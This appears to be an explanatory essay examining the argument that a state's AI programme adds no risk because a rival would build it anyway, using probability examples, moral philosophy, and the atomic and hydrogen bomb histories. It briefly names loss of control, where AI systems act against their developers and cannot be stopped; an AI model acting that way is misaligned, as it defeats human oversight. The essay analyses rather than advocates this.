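# The claim that a state's AI development adds no risk because a rival would build it anyway

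## What the claim says and what would make it true

The replaceability claim is the argument that a state's programme to build advanced artificial intelligence adds no risk, because a rival state would build the same thing if the first one held back. Governments use it to defend national AI programmes and to refuse treaty obligations that would slow them down. The risk people usually have in mind is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' wishes and nobody can stop them, but the same argument is also made about war and misuse. Officials used this reasoning about the atomic and hydrogen bombs, it is common in climate politics, and moral philosophers have debated its everyday version, "if I don't do it, someone else will", since the 1970s.

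The claim's weaker form is that a state's programme adds no risk. Its stronger form is that the programme lowers the risk, because the rival would build the system more carelessly or use it more ruthlessly. DMMF, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the stronger form as the standard retort to any proposal for a pause: "If we don't build AGI, then China will", and that would be an even worse world. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.) President Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" is also an example, since it assumes a race that one side will win. The stronger form, if true, is itself a reason to build, whereas the weaker form would only remove one objection to building.

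### Five premises

The weaker form sounds like a single prediction about a rival. Call the state that makes the claim A and its rival B. Five things then have to hold:

- B can build the system without A.
- B will build it whatever A does.
- B will build it as soon as A would have.
- B's version is as dangerous as A's.
- A second programme adds nothing to the danger of the first.

Most public argument is about whether B is able and willing to build. DMMF doubted both in China's case, citing its trouble with semiconductor supply and the problems that powerful AI might pose for the ruling party. People who replied pointed to China's spending and its large pool of engineers, and one added that countries with only a narrow window of opportunity tend to be the most dangerous. But being able to build without A is a stricter condition than being able to build. If B gets a capability by copying A's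 work or hiring the people who did it, then A's programme is contributing to B's, and B might need many more years to get there alone.

Whether B wants to build needs the same care. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, splits the case for an American AI race into four theses: that some AI technology could give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for world domination; that American dominance would be good; that the United States can get there in time; and that racing is its best option even given how rivals would respond. Debate usually concentrates on the last thesis and takes the others for granted. Advocates of racing commonly support that thesis by saying that China would race anyway. Mateusz worries that a huge American project might provoke the Chinese effort that was used to justify it, in which case the forecast would help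 make itself true.

### A worked example

The counterfactual risk of state A's AI programme is the risk of catastrophe if A builds minus the risk if A abstains, taking into account how its rival, B, would respond.

Suppose that catastrophe has a 10% chance once anyone builds, and that a second builder doesn't change that chance. This would be so if the danger depended on one technical fact, such as whether known methods can control a superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work), because the methods would either work for everybody or fail for everybody. Each state then adds no risk given that the other builds, so the replaceability claim is true of both. Yet together they add the full 10 points, since the risk would be zero if neither built. The claim also requires B to be certain to build without A. If that probability were 70%, the risk would be 7%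 if A abstained, and A's programme would add 3 points.

Suppose instead that each programme carries its own independent 6% risk, as it might if the danger came from accidents and bad decisions inside each one. Both come through safely with a probability of 0.94 × 0.94, about 88.4%, so the risk is 11.6% with both running and 6% with only one. Each state therefore adds 5.6 percentage points, even though its rival is certain to build, will build just as soon and is exactly as dangerous. The claim fails here only because it also assumes that a second programme adds no risk, a premise that is easy to overlook. Real programmes probably fall between these two cases, because developers who use the same methods will share some of the same flaws. With a 6% risk from each programme and some overlap, A adds between 0 and 5.6 points.

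B may also take more care when nobody is chasing it. Suppose B's programme carries a 4% risk at its own pace and a 6% risk in a race. The total risk is then 4% if A abstains and 11.6% if A builds, so A's programme adds 7.6 percentage points. Of these, 5.6 come from A's own development and 2 from B taking less care in a race.

The stronger form of the claim is that A should build because its rival, B, would build less safely. Suppose B's programme carries a 15% risk whatever A does, and A's carries 6%. If A builds alongside B, the chance of getting through both programmes safely is 0.94 × 0.85, or 79.9%, so the total risk rises from 15% to 20.1%. The total would fall to A's 6% only if A's programme displaced B's, by stopping it or making it irrelevant.

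If the risks are independent, A adds p(1 − r) + (r − s) to the total, where p is the risk of A's programme, r is the risk of B's programme when A builds, and s is the risk of B's programme when A does not. Since p(1 − r) is never below zero, a programme that does not displace its rival can lower the total only by making the rival safer, with r far enough below s to offset the risk A adds. With the numbers above, A's presence would have to reduce B's risk from 15% to about 9.6% for the total to stay the same. That could happen if a careful leader's safety methods spread or its example set a standard, but most people expect a race to have the opposite effect.

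Trying to displace a rival can be worthwhile even if success is uncertain. Suppose A has a chance q of displacing B and otherwise develops AI alongside it. The expected risk is 6% × q + 20.1% × (1 − q), which is below 15% when q is above about 36%. This is the best case for the stronger form of the claim, and it depends on whether a lead in AI gives a state the means to end another state's programme. Advocates of racing think it might, because AI that builds its own better successors could widen a lead very quickly. Mateusz doubts it, because the United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to impose the outcome it wanted, and its advantage over China is much smaller. A state that fears losing such a race also has a reason to strike before the other side finishes, so a failed attempt at displacement could raise the risk above 20.1%.

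### Why the date matters

A rival that is certain to build the same system may still build it later, which leaves more time for preparation such as research on control, testing, laws, and agreements between governments. Suppose B would reach the system three years after A, and each year of preparation takes one percentage point off a 10% risk. If A abstains, the risk falls to 7%, so A's programme adds 3 points even though B was certain to succeed eventually.

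The years before a rival builds the same AI are worth having even if nobody uses them well. Killing harms people even though they would have died eventually, because it takes away the time in between. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1988) went further in *What We Together Do*, claiming that killing is wrong only if it shortens the victim's life. A commenter on DMMF's post asked what time frame people meant when they said China would build AGI anyway, and thought it very unlikely within a year but probable within a century. Much of the disagreement is between people who have different time frames in mind.

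Delay has a downside if the state that abstains is the more careful one, because the less careful state then sets the pace. That is a good reason to examine who gains time and what they would do with it, but when the AI is built still matters.

### "Someone else will do it"

Philosophers have mostly studied the argument through the case of a scientist offered a job. Jonathan Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", begins with a researcher who takes a post improving chemical and biological weapons. The researcher admits that it would be better if the country did no such work, but adds, correctly, that another scientist would fill the post. People used the same argument to defend British arms sales to South Africa, so the discussion covered its use by states from the start.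 Glover is troubled by how much the argument would excuse, since somebody will always be willing to work as a contract killer or to oversee the gas chamber at Belsen. Yet he thinks anyone who judges acts by their consequences will find it very hard to fault.

Glover first deals with a related excuse, that one's own contribution is too small to matter. A hundred armed bandits each steal one villager's plate of beans. The next week they feel some scruples, so each bandit takes a single bean from each of the hundred plates. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has taken enough from any one villager to be noticed, and the gang leaves "pleased to have done no harm", in the English text quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013). He answers with a principle of divisibility, which holds that where harm is a matter of degree, a person whose act is one of a hundred that together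 cause it has caused a hundredth of it. Voting is different because an election has a sharp threshold, and one more vote for a candidate who has already won changes nothing.

The worked example contains both patterns. If each programme adds its own 6% risk, the harm is a matter of degree, and a state cannot excuse its share by pointing at the total. Courts have had to consider the same excuse in climate cases. If one builder is enough to create the whole 10% risk, the second builder is like the surplus vote.

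That leaves the true replacement, and here Glover finds the usual objections wanting. "What if everyone did that?" does not help. Once the description of the act includes the fact that others will do it anyway, the question returns the answer one started with. Leave that fact out, and the test can recommend disaster: a state in a balance of deterrence might conclude that it should disarm and, as the only one to do so, face annihilation. What often does defeat the argument, he thinks, is the rest of the consequences. The scientist who refuses can look for useful work instead. A refusal on principle may shift opinion among colleagues. And there are spirals, in which each act changes what the next person does, as in a run on a currency. Where these effects are too small, Glover accepts the argument. He prefers that to a rule he takes from Solzhenitsyn, that evil may come into the world but not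 through me, because other people may pay the price of one's clean hands. (He also thinks that it is sometimes better not to publicise such cases, and he tucks this remark away at the end of the essay.)

His hardest case is an obscure scientist whose refusal nobody would notice, but he says somebody like Bertrand Russell could have made an enormous difference. A great power deciding whether to build advanced AI is much closer to Russell's position. Only a few governments matter and they watch each other closely, so the side effects of its decision are likely to be large. Those effects could be good or bad, because restraint could calm a rival or tempt it.

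Bernard Williams (1973) gives a classic example of the stronger form in *Utilitarianism For and Against*, written with J. J. C. Smart. George, a chemist in poor health with small children, cannot find work. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory for chemical and biological warfare, but George objects to such weapons. The colleague answers that the laboratory will not go away if George refuses, and that the job would go to a man likely to push the research along "with greater zeal". The colleague is offering George the post partly because that man alarms him.

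This is the argument for letting the more careful state build. The laboratory has only one post, so George keeps the zealot out by taking it. But two states can both build, so A's programme does not in itself stop B's.

Utilitarians, as Williams reads them, must tell George to take the post, and he thinks they are wrong. He holds that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and that it is an attack on George's integrity to ask him to set aside his deepest convictions whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would have the best results. In a companion example, a captain invites Jim, a traveller, to shoot one of twenty captives so that the rest can go free. Williams supposes that the utilitarian is probably right in that case, but he adds that if Jim refused and the captain said "you leave me with no alternative", the captain would be lying.

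Integrity is a weak reason for a government to refuse, because it acts for millions of people who would bear the consequences. The remark about the captain applies better, since a rival that builds after A abstains has made its own choice, and so has A if it builds. Williams accepts that George's refusal would mean more zealous weapons research, but he disputes the step from "it makes things no worse" to "it is the right thing to do". A government that had proved its programme added no risk would still need to show that building was right.

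A case in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) bears on the 10 points of risk that the two states add together but neither adds alone. X and Y shoot Parfit at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him, so he would have died even if one of them had held fire. If we consider only the effects of each act, neither man did wrong, which Parfit calls absurd. His solution is that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. The group responsible is the smallest one whose members, had they all acted differently, would have prevented the harm, which excludes bystanders.

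The same book also gives a good argument for the other side. Four people on a platform can raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. One of them could leave to save ten other people elsewhere, and should, because a fifth person would take the empty place. What would happen without you therefore matters in a rescue, and a government can fairly ask its critics to apply the same rule to harm.

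Four years later Parfit moved in that direction himself. In his 1988 draft he withdrew the appeal to sets of acts and wrote that the mistake had been his. Judged by outcomes, X and Y together act wrongly, but neither does individually. Blame is a separate matter that depends on what each intended and had reason to believe. He still thought each should hold back if there is the slightest chance that enough others will, because restraint cannot make things worse and may make them better. This changes if restraint leaves whoever tries it alone worse off. He compares the first situation to a flat valley, where a person can set out alone for higher ground and lose nothing, and the second to a lower peak, where the first step is downhill.

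Much of the dispute over AI is about how much a state would lose by holding back alone. People who ask for unilateral restraint, which means holding back without any promise from the rival, tend to think the state would lose little. A government that fears the rival's lead thinks that both states would be better off if both held back, but that it would be worse off if it held back alone. In that situation, the sensible proposal is a conditional commitment, a promise to hold back for as long as named others do.

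Even "the slightest chance" matters when the stakes are this high. Parfit writes that it may be irrational to think about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but that a nuclear engineer should certainly think about the same chance of killing a million. If any builder brings a 10% risk of catastrophe, and B is 99% certain to build without A, then A's programme adds a tenth of a percentage point to the risk. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, that increase amounts to eight million expected deaths.

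Later writers have criticized the idea of joint harm on other grounds. *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities* (2018) argues that the smallest-group test rests on a simple but natural mistake. One difficulty with the test appears when it is applied to states. If A and B had not both built, one of them would most likely have built alone, and the risk would have been the same 10%. *Overdetermination and Obligation* suggests that whether such acts are wrong depends on intentions, not on the effects of the group. On that view, a state that would keep building after its rival stopped could not use the rival as an excuse.

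### The same claim from the other side

B can make the same claim about A that A makes about B. In the weaker form both can be right at once, as with the shared 10%, provided that each would build regardless. But suppose that each builds only because it expects the other to, like a version of Parfit's gunmen in which each fires only because he believes the other is about to. Then "the rival will build whatever we do" is false for both states, and either could end the race by stopping where the other could see it. To a ministry the two situations look alike, because the rival is building in both. They differ in what the rival would do if A stopped, and its current programme is poor evidence of that.

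Parfit raised this doubt about the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. Many writers called that race a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by arming whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had armed. The description fits only if neither side's choice affects the other's. That may be true of secret research, where each side has to decide before it learns what the other has decided. Parfit thought it doubtful for production and deployment, which the other side can observe and respond to repeatedly. Researchers use game models of AI rivalry to try to work out such responses in detail.

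It is harder for two states to both be right about the stronger form. If "worse" means a higher chance of losing control, at least one government is wrong to think itself the safer builder. If "worse" means that the wrong country ends up in charge, both can be right by their own values, but they are no longer talking about the same risk. Mateusz adds that a state can finish ahead of a rival without being better off than if there had been no race. If A and B both race to finish first and neither displaces the other, the world faces the danger of both programmes.

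## The atomic bomb and the feared German rival, 1939 to 1949

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, began because its founders feared that Germany might get the bomb first. They argued that only a bomb of their own would keep Hitler from using it. They did not claim that their work would add no risk, but their case depended on the same forecast as the replaceability claim, that the rival would build the bomb regardless of what they did. Historians have since checked that forecast against German records. Americans who called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI in 2024 had this project in mind as their model.

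### The grounds for fear

Scientists in Germany first split the uranium atom in 1938. Many physicists who had left Europe thought the Germans might be as much as two years ahead, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. In August 1939, Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard had most likely written. It described bombs of a new type as conceivable but "much less certain" than nuclear power (Einstein 1939, passage reprinted in Carnegie Endowment 2005). The evidence about Germany was thin. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and the son of a senior German official worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating American experiments.

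A much better argument came from Britain in March 1940, when Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, physicists at Birmingham trained in the German tradition, calculated that a pound or so of uranium-235, the rare light form of uranium, would be enough for a bomb. Their figure was far too low, but the physics was right. Frisch and Peierls (1940) admitted in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* that they had no information that anyone else had had the idea. But the theory was all in print, they wrote, so it was "quite conceivable" that Germany was already at work, and a plant to separate the uranium could be small enough to escape notice. They argued that no shelter would protect a city and that the best reply was the threat of a similar bomb. Since separation would take months at the very least, Britain could not wait until it knew that Germany had one.

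The argument works even if there is only a modest chance that Germany is building a bomb, because a German monopoly would be a disaster that a late start could not undo. In 1940 this was a good argument for starting work as insurance. Germany had uranium mines, some of the world's best nuclear physicists and, after it occupied Norway, the only large plant for heavy water, which some reactors need. The Bodleian Libraries' *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, 1940, 1978-1995* records that the memorandum led to a British committee and then to the British and American programmes.

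### What Germany was doing

The German army took charge of uranium research when the war began. In December 1941, with the Russian campaign going badly, an order went out to stop research that would not yield results in time for the war, and the army handed the project back to a civilian research council. By June 1942 the munitions minister, Albert Speer, had concluded that pursuing an atomic bomb was futile and put the money into rockets instead. The Manhattan Project formally started that August, after Germany had given up on building a bomb.

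Reed (2025) notes in *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, a review of the historian Mark Walker's latest book, that the months from autumn 1941 to mid-1942 were decisive for both sides. The Germans decided that a bomb would be too difficult to make during the war, while the Allies decided that it could decide a long war. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, put the whole German budget at about 10 million marks. That was some $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate, compared with $2 billion for the Manhattan Project.

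Historians still disagree about how to describe Germany's nuclear work. Walker holds that whether the German scientists tried to build a bomb depends on what "try" means, since they did what they could with what they had but the state never made the industrial effort. Popp and colleagues reply that the bomb programme did not fail, because it "was never started". They find no German work on the fast-neutron reaction in uranium-235 that makes a bomb explode. The disagreement matters little for judging the Allied forecast, since both sides agree that Germany had no large programme to build the weapon.

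Popp and colleagues think a uranium bomb was out of Germany's reach, but a few plutonium bombs were just possible if a determined project had started by about mid-1940. In their view, the biggest obstacle was that nobody in Germany wrote an equivalent of the Frisch-Peierls memorandum, so officials never had a basis for a decision. Frisch and Peierls wanted their memorandum kept secret because a mere rumour might set a German scientist "thinking along the right lines". An American article published openly in June 1940 showed German physicists the route to plutonium, though they did little with it.

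The Germans had not been racing to build an atomic bomb, and they had not known that anyone else was. When ten captive German scientists heard about Hiroshima in August 1945, they did not believe it. In transcript excerpts in Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (2013), Werner Heisenberg, the leading figure among them, suggests that "some dilettante in America" had bluffed the authorities.

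### Could the Allies have known sooner?

Some of the evidence was in German journals, which published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by people any bomb project would have needed. Peierls went through them for the first few years of the war, found no sign of a crash programme and called the results reassuring. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, where the bombs were designed, wrote to a security officer about a German paper that seemed to show ignorance of a decisive point, but warned that the ignorance might be feigned. Popp and colleagues, who found the letter, think the Americans probably never studied the open German literature systematically. Such a study would have cost almost nothing compared with the American bomb programme, and its findings might have called that programme into question.

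Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), a popular account, goes further. It claims that by summer 1942 the British knew from a source at the Norwegian plant that heavy water was going to only two addresses, one of them an academic institute, and that they did not tell the Americans. But this is weak evidence against a German bomb project, because a uranium separation plant would not have needed heavy water, and Frisch and Peierls had warned that such a plant might be inconspicuous.

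It is hard to prove that a rival is not building something. Heisenberg later said he had tried to pass word to the Allies, through the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, that German scientists were not working on a bomb. Reed doubts that such a message would have helped, because the Allies would probably have taken it for disinformation and worked harder. Popp and colleagues concede that no sensible intelligence officer would have relied on journal articles either.

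Better proof came from the Alsos Mission, an American unit that followed the advancing armies to seize German laboratories, papers and scientists. At Strasbourg in November 1944, its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found what he later called "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes him as adding that this was eight months before the first American test.

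### Los Alamos after the premise failed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had joined for the same reason given in the memorandum. He had thought of the bomb in February 1939 and tried to put it out of his mind. After the invasion of Poland, he decided that the Allies needed a bomb so that nobody would use one, as he explained in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*. Once he saw the scale of the American effort, he doubted that Germany could match it, but he stayed in case the Germans had found a shortcut. When he learned late in 1944 that they had given up, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

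Rotblat's departure has become something of a legend, which Wellerstein (2012) complicates in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*. Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown argues that he was partly pushed out, because a dispute over French scientists gave the head of the British team a reason to remove non-British members. His wife and family were also trapped in Poland. In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat gives another reason: at a dinner in March 1944, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Yet Rotblat stayed for about eight months after the dinner, so the news about Germany probably mattered more in his decision.

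Hardly anyone followed Rotblat. One reason may be that Groves tried to limit the spread of the news from Germany so that people would keep working, according to Stan Norris's reply to Wellerstein's post. But when Rotblat discussed the question with colleagues, the reason for staying he heard most often was curiosity about whether the calculations would come true. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers.

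Unlike Germany, Japan was not feared as a rival in building the bomb. The CERN Courier notes that people at Los Alamos commonly knew it lacked the resources to make one. The argument for building the bomb as a deterrent therefore no longer applied, and an argument for using it had replaced it. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, describes a gradual shift from building a deterrent to building a first-strike weapon. On this reading, scientists such as Szilard turned against the bomb because the project's goal had changed, not because they had changed their minds.

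The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and Popp and colleagues think its momentum made stopping unthinkable. A programme of that size had acquired other reasons to continue once the danger of a German bomb had passed. Forty years later Rotblat wrote that, because he was not an absolute pacifist, he could not guarantee that he would act differently if a similar situation arose.

### The Soviet copy

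Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was learning from the Allied work. Soviet leaders had heard that both the United States and Germany were trying to build a bomb, and in February 1943 they started a programme under the physicist Igor Kurchatov. The German project, which barely existed, thus also helped to justify the Soviet one. The Soviet programme had only about twenty physicists during the war. It sped up in 1945, after Moscow learned of the first American test, code-named Trinity, the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reports.

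The most important spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born communist in the British team. In 1944 he worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, a way of separating uranium-235, and from that August he worked on the bomb itself at Los Alamos. Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root* recounts that in October 1945, a month after one of his reports, Soviet intelligence sent a detailed plan of the plutonium bomb to Lavrenti Beria, who directed the Soviet project. David Greenglass, a machinist, passed on sketches of the moulds for the explosive lenses that squeeze the plutonium. Allan Nunn May, a British physicist in Canada, handed over samples of uranium. Theodore Hall, who was nineteen when he decided to spy at Los Alamos, never faced charges. Newser's *Newly Uncovered Atomic Spy May Have Been Key for Soviets* (2020) covers the discovery of a fourth spy there.

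The Soviet government set a deadline of 1 January 1948 for its first atomic test, which took place in August 1949. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2017), a research project on Russian arsenals, describes the device as "essentially a copy" of the one the Americans had exploded in 1945.

### How much time the spies saved

American estimates made soon after the arrests are similar. In a November 1950 interview, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, Gordon Dean, said that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet work by one to two years (Papers Past, *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*). The staff study in the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951) estimated that four spies had saved the Soviets 18 months or more. The Federation of American Scientists later cited estimates of about two years.

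The congressional figure is a judgement by analogy. The staff estimated that the American project would have been at least 18 months further ahead if it had known early in the war what the Soviets knew by the end of 1945. Their assessment also included Bruno Pontecorvo, a reactor physicist who fled to the Soviet Union in 1950, although they had no proof that he passed on anything before the 1949 test.

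Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, doubts that anyone can put a number on how much espionage helped the Soviet bomb project. Soviet scientists did not fully trust the stolen material and repeated the work themselves. More importantly, most of the labour in a bomb goes into making the uranium or plutonium, and the Soviets had to work out most of that on their own. American spending fits this pattern. Up to the end of 1945, the two sites that made these materials cost about $1.6 billion, while Los Alamos cost about $74 million. Fuchs did know one production method thoroughly, but it made uranium-235, and the first Soviet bomb used plutonium.

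Yuli Khariton, who helped lead the Soviet design work, and Yuri Smirnov argued for the physicists in *The Khariton version* (1993). They reject the idea that intelligence officers, not scientists, produced the bomb, and they point to the strength of Soviet nuclear physics before 1941. Both camps had reputations at stake, since Russian intelligence had begun releasing its atomic files when its standing was low. But even the congressional staff did not suggest that the Soviet Union could never have broken the American monopoly unaided. In 1951 the Soviet Union tested a design with half the weight and twice the force of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. This shows real skill, though by then its designers had learned from building the copy of the American design. If the usual estimates are right, an unaided first test would have come in 1950 or 1951.

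Those dates assume that the Americans built the bomb and kept its details secret, but the replaceability claim has to be tested against a world in which they never built it. In that world, Soviet scientists would also have lacked the proof, from Trinity and Hiroshima, that a bomb worked, and Stalin would have had less reason to expand a project of twenty physicists into a national industry. It therefore seems that American restraint would have delayed a Soviet bomb by at least one to two years, though nobody has a good estimate of the maximum delay.

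A defender of the programme can still say that some state would eventually have built the bomb, and that it was better for the United States to be first than for Stalin to be the only one with it. That may be right, but the programme's founders had justified it by the threat from Germany, which never built a bomb. The Soviet Union very probably could have built one by itself, but it had one by 1949 partly because of the American work that the claim would excuse. The Soviet test that year gave the United States a nuclear rival, which it had not had in 1944, and within months American officials were arguing over whether to respond with a hydrogen bomb.

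## The decision to build the hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1955

The replaceability claim fits the American decision to build the hydrogen bomb much better than the Manhattan Project. Germany never had a large bomb programme for the Allies to race against, but the Soviet Union was already studying the hydrogen bomb when American officials began to argue about it in 1949. Soviet scientists tested one in the megaton range in 1955.

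A hydrogen bomb uses an ordinary atomic bomb to start fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei. Its main fuel, a heavy form of hydrogen called deuterium, is cheap, so designers can keep enlarging the explosion by adding more. American physicists called the idea the "Super". By 1949 they had studied it for seven years without finding a design that worked.

### The advisers' report

Truman announced the first Soviet atomic test on 23 September 1949. Less than two weeks later Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the commission that ran the American atomic weapons programme, called for a hydrogen bomb effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project to keep the country ahead. Edward Teller, a physicist who had promoted the bomb since the early 1940s, was soon lobbying for it too. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in a 1982 essay in The New York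 Review of Books that hardly anyone outside the government knew about the debate.

The Commission turned to its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), which met on 29 and 30 October with Robert Oppenheimer in the chair. Its members wanted the Commission to look into making more bomb material, and they asked for more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield. They gave a concerted effort a better than even chance of producing the Super within five years, but they objected that its only use would be to destroy a vast area, and the people in it, with a single bomb.

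All eight members present agreed that an all-out effort would be wrong, but they disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, signed an annex saying that the United States should never build the weapon, whatever other countries did. They hoped that this example would set some limit to total war. When people argued that the Russians might build a Super, the six replied that an American one would not deter them, and that if the Russians ever used theirs, the large American stock of atomic bombs would be about as effective in retaliation. They also thought it by no means certain that the Soviet Union would have the weapon within a decade, which proved too optimistic.

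The physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi wrote a separate annex. They condemned the weapon in harsher moral terms than the majority, calling it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But where the majority had recommended unilateral restraint, Fermi and Rabi were moving towards a commitment that depended on what the Russians did. They wanted Truman to invite other nations to join a solemn pledge not to develop or build such weapons. They argued that the pledge would not need inspectors, because other countries could probably detect any test from a distance, and American atomic bombs would be enough to punish a cheat. At a hearing in 1954, Fermi explained that he had wanted "to outlaw the thing before it was born" (Polenberg 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

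### "Can the Russians do it?"

The commissioners split three to two against the Super, and Truman sought advice from Dean Acheson, the secretary of state; Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense; and David Lilienthal, who chaired the Commission and opposed the weapon. Acheson talked to Oppenheimer and Conant but could not see why Stalin would follow an American example. Bundy, who admired Oppenheimer, concedes that neither he nor Conant ever gave a solid reason to think Stalin would.

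Meanwhile the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent Truman a paper whose main points were that a Soviet hydrogen bomb would be intolerable if the United States had none, and that an American decision to hold back would not stop another country from developing one. The second point is the replaceability claim's forecast about the rival, stated as fact. By 19 January 1950 Truman had let Acheson know that he thought the paper made good sense.

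The three advisers met Truman for seven minutes on 31 January. According to Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, who probably heard the story from Acheson, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" Everyone nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice. According to a blog post from Oxford University Press, Truman had made up his mind beforehand and asked, "What the hell are we waiting for?" The two accounts are compatible, and in neither does he ask what would happen if the United States waited.

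In his public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) promised to continue the work only until there was a satisfactory plan for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet government had repeatedly rejected the American plan, which dated from 1946 and called for an elaborate international authority, so the promise was less conditional than it sounded. In March Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort.

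He gave that order before anyone knew how to build the weapon. Within months, calculations by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and others showed that Teller's design would need enormous amounts of tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, and would probably still fizzle. Hirsch and Mathews (1990) point out in *The H-Bomb* that a reactor making one kilogram of tritium could instead have made about 70 kilograms of plutonium, enough for more than a dozen atomic bombs. Early in 1951 Ulam and Teller found a different design, in which radiation from an atomic bomb squeezes a separate capsule of fusion fuel until it ignites. Nearly all later hydrogen bombs use this two-stage design. So the advisers who nodded in January 1950 were predicting that the Russians could build something Americans did not yet know how to build.

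### What the Soviet Union was doing

American scientists set off the first two-stage device, code-named Mike, on 1 November 1952. It released more than 10 megatons, the energy of 10 million tons of TNT, but it was an experimental apparatus weighing about 80 tons, not a usable weapon. On 12 August 1953 Soviet scientists tested a bomb that an aircraft could carry. They called it the Layer Cake because it had alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel. It yielded 400 kilotons, some 20 times as much as the Nagasaki bomb. They tested a two-stage bomb on 22 November 1955, which yielded 1.6 megatons after its designers had halved its power.

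Americans have usually dismissed the Layer Cake as not a true hydrogen bomb because about 80% of its energy came from fission. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist 2017) notes that the same was true of the American Mike device. The more important difference is that the Layer Cake's yield could not be raised much beyond a megaton, while a two-stage bomb like Mike has no obvious limit. The American lead was nine months if one counts the Layer Cake test of 1953, or three years if one counts the Soviet two-stage test of 1955.

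There is good evidence that Soviet scientists became interested in the hydrogen bomb without needing an American decision to build one. The directors of the Soviet atomic project had it on their agenda by October 1945, according to Physics Today (1996). In 1948, after Klaus Fuchs had passed on documents about the American work, the government assigned a theory group under the physicist Igor Tamm to study it. Andrei Sakharov joined the group and soon came up with the Layer Cake design. The state also had the means. The historian David Holloway cites official figures for 1951 in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that show more than 600,000 people working on the Soviet nuclear project in some capacity.

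Sakharov thought that American restraint would have achieved nothing, though he later became the Soviet Union's best-known dissident and had little reason to flatter or excuse its rulers. In a passage quoted in EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov*, he wrote that the Soviet side would have taken any American renunciation for a trick or for stupidity, and would have sought to "avoid the trap and immediately take advantage of the enemy's stupidity". He knew the weapons programme from the inside, but he was a young physicist in 1950 and had no part in Stalin's decisions. Holloway also doubts, in *Stalin and the Bomb*, that Stalin would have shown similar restraint, and cites his malevolent and suspicious character, according to a notice in the book catalogue Amok Dispatch.

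German Goncharov, who worked at the Soviet weapons laboratory from the 1950s, had access to presidential papers closed to foreign scholars. He writes in *The Race Accelerates* that Soviet officials had recommendations for a hydrogen bomb programme ready by mid-1949, but the leaders put off any new decision until Truman made his announcement. Four days after the announcement, a special committee took up the subject, and on 26 February 1950 the Council of Ministers ordered the development of a bomb. Bundy, writing before the Russian archives opened, had supposed that Stalin might have decided before Truman did.

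It seems very likely that Stalin would have given the order later anyway, because the recommendations had been made and the physicists were already at work. But the Joint Chiefs had wrongly assumed that the Soviet programme would go ahead at the same speed whatever the United States did. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, concludes from Goncharov's documents that Truman's decision, the Mike test and a further American test in March 1954 each made the Soviet effort more urgent. A month after Mike, for example, Lavrenti Beria told the project's leaders to put every effort into finishing the Layer Cake.

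### Did Mike's fallout give the secret away?

Mike may also have given the Soviet Union technical help. The compressed fuel in a two-stage bomb releases such a dense burst of neutrons that uranium nuclei absorb many of them and turn into very heavy elements. Scientists discovered two elements, einsteinium and fermium, in Mike's debris. A skilled team that collected the fallout might therefore have inferred that the fuel had been highly compressed, which was the key to the design.

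Hirsch and Mathews argued that Soviet scientists may well have learned the principle from the fallout of the Mike test. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, told them that the three years between Mike and the Soviet test of 1955 were about as long as he would have expected Soviet scientists to need if they had started from the fallout. He also said that British scientists had told him in 1960 that they worked out the principle from Soviet debris supplied by the United States. But Bethe admitted that he could not prove that Soviet scientists had done the same with American debris.

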